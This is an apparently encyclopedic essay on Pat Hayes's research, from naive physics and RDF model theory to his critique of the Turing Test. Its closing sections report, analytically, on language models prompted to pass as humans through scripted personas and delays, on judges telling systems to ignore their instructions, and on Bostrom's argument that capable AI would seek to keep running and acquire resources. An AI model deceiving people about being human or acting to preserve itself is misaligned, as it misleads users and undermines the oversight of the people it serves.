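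Programs can also learn some everyday physics without written axioms. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, a model trained to predict hidden parts of videos, picked out physically impossible events with 98% accuracy on the IntPhys test. Most of the models tested on IntPhys 2, a harder successor released later that year, did little better than chance.

### McDermott's critique

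The most influential attack on Hayes's project came from McDermott, who had been part of it. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), he argued that progress had been slight because the project depended on an unspoken assumption that much of thought is deduction, or close to it. In deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and McDermott thought that little everyday reasoning works that way. Someone who sees an empty soda cup concludes that somebody drank the soda, which is a sensible explanation, but the soda might have been poured down the sink. Likewise, people can rarely prove that a plan will work.

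McDermott concluded that if deduction covers too little, researchers can't tell whether a program's knowledge is adequate until they can explain how the program gets from that knowledge to its conclusions. They therefore can't just write down the facts and leave the program for later.

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed his article with replies. Hayes titled his reply "A Critique of Pure Treason", a joke at the expense of a former ally. Hayes's defense of logic had never depended on the claim that people think by deduction. He used logic to state what a reasoner knows, and the Manifesto left open how a program should use that knowledge. Similarly, a compiler can be correct according to a mathematical description of a programming language without containing any of that mathematics.

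Other replies supported one half of this defense. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott about deduction. He noted that two agents with the same beliefs might be intelligent or stupid, depending on what they want and which inferences they bother to make. But he thought McDermott was too pessimistic in giving up on writing knowledge down first, and that researchers should write down a program's preferences and plans this way as well as its facts.

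McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) defended logic but called Hayes's Manifesto "on the wrong track" because its "space time tubes" made most common-sense reasoning needlessly cumbersome. McCarthy agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction, but maintained that deduction is essential to it. He predicted that anyone who built a rival language for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic.

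McDermott was right about the soda cup, and defending logic as a language does not fully answer his argument. McCarthy tested a theory by whether the desired conclusions followed from it. If many desired conclusions are good guesses that do not follow, researchers need some account of good guessing to apply the test. Birnbaum (1991) was fair to both sides in *Rigor mortis*. He credited the logicists with showing how much depends on the content and vocabulary of a mind, but blamed their "dream of a completely use-independent characterization of knowledge" for distracting them from it.

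### Time and Cyc

At Rochester, Hayes worked on time with James Allen, who had listed the 13 ways in which two intervals can be related, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". Allen and Hayes showed in 1985 that a single relation, "meets", is enough to define them all. One interval meets another if it ends exactly where the other begins. "Before" then becomes

before(i, j) ↔ ∃k (meets(i, k) ∧ meets(k, j))

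so i is before j if some interval k fills the gap between them. This also helps with an old puzzle about switching on a lamp. If time consists of points, there is a point at which the dark period gives way to the light one, and the lamp must be either on or off at that point. With intervals, darkness meets light and no further question arises. Points are still useful for clock times, though, and the account of action that Hayes was developing in 1998 drew on both.

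Cyc, the project whose West Coast branch Hayes later directed, came closest to the scale he had called for. Lenat started it in 1984, and by 2023 it had tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Lenat's team shared Hayes's view that common sense is large and that somebody has to write it down. But they built the reasoning program alongside the knowledge and covered far more than physics. They also gave up on a single consistent theory and divided the knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. Cyc therefore tests only part of the Manifesto. It shows that people can write down enormous numbers of everyday facts, but not whether they should do so before building a reasoning program.

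### A model theory for the web

In the late 1990s the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, took up a much simpler kind of knowledge representation, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). RDF states facts as triples of subject, property and object. The first version, in 1999, had no model theory, and developers disagreed about what some triples meant. Hayes had predicted this problem in 1977 for any notation without a model theory.

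On the W3C's mailing list for RDF and logic, Klyne (2001) told Hayes that two of his old papers, "In Defence of Logic" and the second Manifesto, had helped him understand interpretation. Klyne thought a short introduction to model theory might help too, and Hayes offered to find or write one. Hayes went on to write the model theory of RDF, which became a W3C standard in February 2004, and Klyne co-edited another part of the standard.

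Consider the triple "cup contains water", where each word is short for a web address. An interpretation first connects the names with things:

| Name | Thing |
|---|---|
| cup | c, a particular cup |
| contains | k, a property |
| water | w, some water |

It then gives each property a list of pairs, called its extension. The triple is true if the pair of its subject and object, (c, w), is in the extension of its property, k. So the triple is true if the extension of k is {(c, w)}, and false if the extension is empty.

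RDF needs the separate step from k to its extension. Anyone on the web may want to describe a property, for example by stating who defined it, so a property has to be a thing like any other. RDF also has a property called "type" that can apply to itself. If a property were simply its set of pairs, the set for "type" would have to appear inside one of its own pairs, which standard set theory forbids. With a separate extension, "type" can appear in its own list of pairs without contradiction.

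RDF also has blank nodes, which stand for things without naming them. Replace "cup" with a blank node and the triple reads "something contains water", or

∃x contains(x, water)

This is true if at least one thing in the interpretation can take the place of x. Here c can, so the new triple follows from the original one. The original does not follow from the new one, because the thing that takes the place of x might be a bucket.

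Programmers have not always used blank nodes this way. Alejandro Mallea and colleagues found in 2011 that publishers often used them just to avoid inventing a name, and that other standards treated them inconsistently. Blank nodes also make it harder to check whether one set of triples follows from another. This problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Hayes came to think RDF needed repair. In a keynote to the International Semantic Web Conference in 2009, he proposed placing triples on "surfaces", an idea he took from the 19th-century logician Charles Sanders Peirce. A surface would make clear where a blank node applies, and surfaces that negate their contents would give RDF the full power of first-order logic.

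The 2004 document on the semantics of RDF describes itself as the joint work of a committee, though some accounts suggest that Hayes wrote it alone. He clearly did most of the writing, and he is the only editor named apart from Brian McBride, the series editor. The document credits Christopher Menzel, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, with the idea of separate extensions, and Peter Patel-Schneider and Herman ter Horst with finding major errors in the drafts. Patel-Schneider co-edited the 2014 revision.

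Hayes played a smaller part in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which also became a standard in 2004. OWL adds ways to define classes, so that a publisher can state that every cup has at most one handle, or that nothing is both a cup and a liquid. Patel-Schneider, Hayes and Ian Horrocks edited the document that defines its meaning. Logicians wanted a restricted language in which a program could always work out what follows, while RDF's users wanted to keep the freedom to say anything about anything. To accommodate both, the document gives OWL two model theories, one for each group.

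Common Logic, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2007, was closer to Hayes's original interests. It is a framework for exchanging first-order logic between programs that use different notations. Hayes and Menzel were the main designers, and Harry Delugach edited the standard. The design also uses separate extensions, so a name can refer to a thing in one sentence and serve as a relation in the next while the logic remains first-order.

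Hayes also helped address the problem that triples do not record who asserts them. In 2005 he, Jeremy Carroll, Christian Bizer and Patrick Stickler proposed "named graphs", sets of triples that each have a name, so that other triples could state where a set came from and whether to trust it. The 2014 revision of RDF adopted collections of such graphs, but the working group could not agree on what a graph's name refers to and left that part of the standard without a full model theory.

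A W3C group has been working since 2022 on the next version, RDF 1.2, which was still in draft in 2025. RDF 1.2 lets one triple refer to another, so a publisher can record who claimed that the cup contains water without asserting that it does.

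## Work with Kenneth Ford and views on the goals and dangers of AI

Kenneth Ford served in the US Navy, earned a doctorate in computer science at Tulane University in 1988, and ran IHMC from its founding until January 2025. Years before Hayes joined the institute, he and Ford edited a book on the frame problem, *Reasoning Agents in a Dynamic World* (1991). In 1993 they published a reply, with J. Adams-Webber, to Joseph Rychlak, a clinical psychologist who had argued that AI could not work. Hayes moved to Pensacola in 1996, not long before Ford left for about two years to set up an information technology center at NASA.

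IHMC is a not-for-profit institute that tries to extend people's abilities to move, perceive and think. Hayes worked at the theoretical end. Besides the projects on geography and action, he was developing a theory of meaning for representations that mix symbols with pictures. On a map, for example, the names have their meaning by convention, while the distances resemble real distances, and he wanted a single theory to cover both. On expertise, he looked for a position between taking experts at their word and dismissing what they know as local myth. Some group chooses experts for their role, and their knowledge is personal and fallible. But he thought something like natural selection acts on ideas, which is a reason to believe some of that knowledge is sound.

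Hayes also listed a series of replies to popular "proofs" that AI is impossible. He and Ford had already made a joke out of this work.

### The Simon Newcomb Awards

*The Simon Newcomb Awards* (Hayes and Ford 1995), published in the spring issue of *AI Magazine*, announced a prize for "the silliest arguments against AI published each year". Newcomb was an eminent astronomer who argued, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, that manned flight was impossible. He argued, for example, that only speed keeps an airplane up, so the pilot could never stop. Hayes and Ford wanted similarly silly arguments, preferably from a distinguished scholar in another field. They ruled out bare assertions that computers lack intuition, complaints about old predictions, and appeals to continental philosophers. They also ruled out claims that successful AI would make the world worse, so the prize concerned whether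 AI is possible, not whether it is dangerous.

There were four winners. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, received a lifetime achievement award. Rychlak won for arguing that computers depend on the exclusive "or" (one or the other, but not both) and so can never fully grasp the inclusive "or", which allows both. In fact a programmer can build the inclusive kind from the exclusive kind in one line:

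x or y = (x xor y) xor (x and y)

The physicist Roger Penrose won for a more serious argument, based on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof. Gödel showed that for any formal system F that includes arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that is true if F is consistent, but that a consistent F cannot prove. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, and could not do so if the mathematician's reasoning were just the working of F. He concluded that human reasoning is not an algorithm.

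The trouble is what the mathematician can actually see, which is that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too:

F ⊢ Con(F) → G

Here ⊢ means "proves" and Con(F) means "F is consistent". To get from this to G, someone has to know that F is consistent, but Gödel's second theorem implies that F cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. Penrose's argument therefore requires mathematicians to know for certain that their own reasoning contains no contradictions. Hayes and Ford credited him with openly acknowledging this. They gave him the prize for his justification, that mathematicians are in direct contact with a Platonic world of mathematical truths.

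Their diagnosis was right but not new. When Alan Turing met the same objection in 1950, he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines, as Saygin, Cicekli and Akman recount in *Turing Test* (2000). The failure of a proof against AI does not show that AI is possible.

The prize for John Searle is harder to defend. His "Chinese room" argument imagines a man who answers letters in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. Hayes and Ford admitted that calling the argument silly was controversial after more than a decade of debate, and Hayes himself had discussed it in a published symposium in 1992. They justified the prize by citing Searle's later claim that, under some description, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

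Ford and Hayes continued the joke in *The 1996 Simon Newcomb Award*, where they complained that AI might be unique in how often and how fiercely people attacked it.

### The Turing Test as an experiment

At the 1995 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal, Hayes and Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that their own field should give up the goal Turing had set for it.

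In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman each try to convince a judge, in writing, that they are the woman. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Most people take him to mean that the judge should now try to tell the human from the machine, which Hayes and Ford called the "species test". They thought Turing may have meant what he wrote, so that the judge is still trying to identify the woman and doesn't know that one player is a machine. They called this the "gender test" and thought it rather clever, because the judge would not be looking for signs of a machine.

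They objected to both versions as experiments. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, because the experimenter may have missed one. Suppose a machine can really win only 30% of its games, and it plays ten. By the usual standard, its score counts as worse than guessing only if guessing would do that badly less than 5% of the time, which in ten games means one win or none. The machine has about an 85% chance of winning more than that, so it will probably "pass". A pass may show that the machine is intelligent or only that the judge asked the wrong questions. Identifying the right questions requires the account of intelligence that Turing had hoped to avoid.

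Turing specified almost nothing about the judge. Hayes and Ford pointed to research by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women use more color words than men, such as "crimson" and "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A well-read judge would look for this, so a good impostor would have to know it too. Every new finding about how men and women talk changes what both players need to know, so the game has no stable end point.

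The competition also rewards the wrong skill. A woman who says "crimson" is just talking, while the impostor has to think constantly about the impression he makes. In the species test, the machine must hide any ability that people lack and persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. One winner of the Loebner competition, an annual Turing Test, mistyped words on purpose and corrected them at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that the test asks researchers to build "an artificial con artist".

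They had other complaints:

- The test cannot measure partial progress, since a player who is unconvincing 10% of the time will almost always lose.
- Judges keep changing their minds about what is human. In Pascal's day, arithmetic seemed to require a mind, and some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.
- One player in every game must be judged a machine, so half of humanity would fail.

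The last of these is weak, because two equally convincing players who meet many times will each lose about half the games, and this does not divide humanity into people who pass and people who fail. Hayes and Ford were also careless with Turing's numbers. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. They described a machine that succeeds 70% of the time in conversations of about ten minutes, which is a much harder target.

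### Why copy people?

Hayes and Ford thought imitating people was the wrong aim, so a better experiment would not have satisfied them. Dogs can think to some extent but would lose every imitation game, and a machine with a dog's abilities would be a real achievement. A program with exactly human abilities would add little, because there are already plenty of humans. Hayes and Ford wanted machines that amplify people's thinking as hydraulic power amplifies their muscles. Such machines could have a narrow range of abilities. Critics called expert systems, which are programs with specialized knowledge, "idiot savants", but Hayes and Ford said they looked forward to owning several to mow the lawn and do their taxes.

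Hayes and Ford compared AI with flight. For centuries people tried to fly by copying birds, and around 1900 an American inventor patented a flying suit covered in feathers. Copying was sensible when nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. But engineers made progress when they stopped copying and worked on separate problems such as lift, lateral stability, and the control of pitch and yaw. The resulting science then explained birds. A gull's wing is too complicated to suggest the idea of an airfoil, but people who understand airfoils can see that it is one. Hayes and Ford observed that "No aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight," since airplanes still cannot land on a branch.

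Hayes and Ford called this part of the paper "On Computational Wings", and reused the title for a 1998 article in *Scientific American Presents*. The comparison with flight was not original. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Whitby (1997) traces his own version to publications of 1987 and 1988, and also argues that AI should build "intellectual tools". He thought AI needed an account of intelligence that mentions neither people nor machines, just as aerodynamics explains flight without mentioning birds, and he did not think it had one. Hayes and Ford thought that computer science already supplied the equivalent of aerodynamics.

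Finally, Hayes and Ford argued that the Turing Test had damaged the field. In 1994 a writer in *The Atlantic* called traditional AI "a backwater at best", partly because no program could converse convincingly. Hayes and Ford replied that he was right if the goal was to pass the test, and that the mistake was letting people think it was. Researchers in computer vision had a clear problem of their own and no use for the test, so they tended to stop calling their work AI. Cameras and photocopiers used ideas from AI without being called AI. Hayes and Ford wanted the field to reclaim this work, and proposed that any part of computer science could belong to AI if it helped a machine act more intelligently or amplified human intelligence.

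That definition is so broad that it hardly separates AI from the rest of computing. But it was generous of Hayes, a logician, to include methods different from his own. Machine translation researchers were then divided between those who represented meaning explicitly, as Hayes had throughout his career, and those who applied statistics to large collections of text. Many people counted only the first approach as AI. Hayes and Ford saw no reason to exclude statistics, and they advised trying whatever works or seems plausible.

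### Replies from defenders of the test

Some of the objections apply more to a short party game than to the test as its defenders understand it. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, does not mention Hayes and Ford's paper, but he rejects the idea that a machine could pass in a single evening. The machine must be able to correspond with anyone as a pen pal, for a lifetime if necessary. Over such a period, a lucky run or a dull judge would matter much less. Harnad also thinks words alone are not enough, and prefers a robot that can deal with objects and people as well as humans do. This answers the complaint that the test ignores vision and robotics, but it requires the machine to be even more like a human.

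Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats success as evidence that varies in strength. Doing well in many long games against skilled players is stronger evidence of a machine's intelligence than winning a single short game. Judges can also give probabilities instead of verdicts, which yields a finer score. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, adds that researchers can make the task easier or harder by changing the age or verbal ability of the human player. The test can therefore measure partial progress, although she doubts that anyone knows whether this would help researchers progress from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

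Saygin and her colleagues read the game with a man and a woman as a comparison between two impostors. The man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, and the machine succeeds if it fools the judge as often as the man does. On this reading, the man's score measures how easily the judges can be fooled, so it may also supply the kind of control that Hayes and Ford thought the game lacked.

Proudfoot goes further in her own interpretation of Turing. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", and she takes him to mean that whether a machine thinks depends partly on how people respond to it. If so, the test is supposed to measure the judge's reaction. Hayes and Ford assumed that intelligence does not depend on judges' opinions, so their demand for a cleverer judge will not much trouble someone who accepts Proudfoot's reading.

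Proudfoot points out that Turing never said a thinking machine must pass his test, so a dog's failure does not count against him. But Hayes and Ford were mainly attacking the test as a goal for research, and a goal can be too narrow even if everything that passes is intelligent. Proudfoot thinks this dispute depends on whether "thinking" names something that insects and people share, or whether humans set the standard for it, as a metal bar in Paris once did for the meter.

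### A machine passes

Hayes and Ford wrote that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Thirty years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) showed otherwise in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games.

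The systems included two language models, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without instructions to play a particular character. For comparison, the researchers added an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The figures show how often judges picked the machine as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, in character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
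| Llama 3.1, in character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

This was a sudden change. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) had reported a three-player test only two months before. Jones and Bergen cite it among studies in which judges correctly identified older models as machines more than 90% of the time.

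Jones and Bergen cite Hayes and Ford on the danger of trying to confirm that there is no difference, and they dealt with it well. The judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were not just guessing. More importantly, GPT-4.5 playing a persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups, which is a measurable difference, so the objection does not apply to that result. It still applies to Llama's 45% win rate among undergraduates, which was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. The win rates also form a scale, so the experiment measured partial success.

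The complaint about con artists has held up much better. The instructions told the model to act as a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out periods, usually answers in fewer than five words and knows little about the world. The software delayed each message to imitate reading, thinking and typing, much as the Loebner program had imitated human mistakes. Without the character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Hayes and Ford had predicted that AI would be far better than people at some things and oddly bad at others, and that passing the test would require disguising this.

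Hayes and Ford's worry about judges also still applies. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they said something strange or told the system to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges had come to treat ignorance as a sign of humanity, and it was a fairly reliable one. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how human a machine seems rather than directly measuring intelligence, which is close to what Hayes and Ford had said.

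Hayes and Ford were less successful with their claim that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. GPT-4.5 and Llama were trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and they were built as general-purpose systems rather than to pass the Turing test. In this case imitation was a good way to make a useful machine, contrary to what the history of flight would suggest.

### Superhuman AI

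Hayes commented on the danger of superhuman AI in at least two co-authored publications. In a footnote to the 1995 paper, he and Ford suggested that people worry because they imagine a superhuman intelligence with superhuman political ambition and a human weakness for temptation. They wrote that building such a thing "might indeed be unwise", but that even the imitation game did not require it.

*Cognitive Orthoses* (2015) returned to the subject at greater length. Ford and Hayes wrote it as the introduction to a special issue of *AI Magazine*, with the philosopher Clark Glymour and with James Allen, who had earlier worked with Hayes on theories of time. In the contents of *Vol. 36 No. 4* (2015), it comes directly after an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, whose signatories included Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis.

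The four men noted that critics who used to call AI impossible now called it inevitable and the greatest danger humanity had ever faced. They thought opinion about flight had changed in the same way, since by the 1920s nobody doubted that airplanes could fly, and campaigners wanted to ban them as too dangerous. They argued that the fear of AI comes from the old ambition to build an artificial human. In their view, HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is dangerous because it is "too human", not because it is too intelligent. They wanted applied AI to produce "cognitive orthoses" instead, which support thinking as eyeglasses support sight. They expected computers to become people's "amplifiers and teammates" rather than their rivals, and thought most applications of AI so far had been good for society.

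The parallel with flight is weaker here than it was in 1995. Newcomb was wrong that airplanes could not fly, but the people who feared them had reason to, as the bombing of cities in the Second World War showed. The critics' new argument is not wrong just because they used to make a different one.

The danger also does not depend on human motives. Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence*, published the year before, that a very capable system would have reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help achieve almost any goal. A machine could act on those reasons without ambition or greed. Hayes and his coauthors did not answer this argument. Their best reply would be that eyeglasses have no goals, which is a good reply as long as engineers build only things like eyeglasses. It does not apply to machines that pursue goals on their own, and such machines can still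 be useful to people.

Neither publication estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Ford spoke on his own about critics of AI such as Elon Musk in *Ken Ford talks about AI, its critics, and research at IHMC*, a 2017 episode of IHMC's podcast STEM-Talk, but his opinions there are not evidence of what Hayes thinks.

In 2025, Jones and Bergen warned of a more immediate danger from machines that can pass as human, which they called "counterfeit people", a phrase borrowed from Dennett. They wrote that whoever controls these machines could use them to deceive people and influence their opinions. Hayes and Ford's view of AI fits this warning rather well, since they had objected to building artificial con artists from the start, though mainly because they thought it was a silly use of researchers' time.
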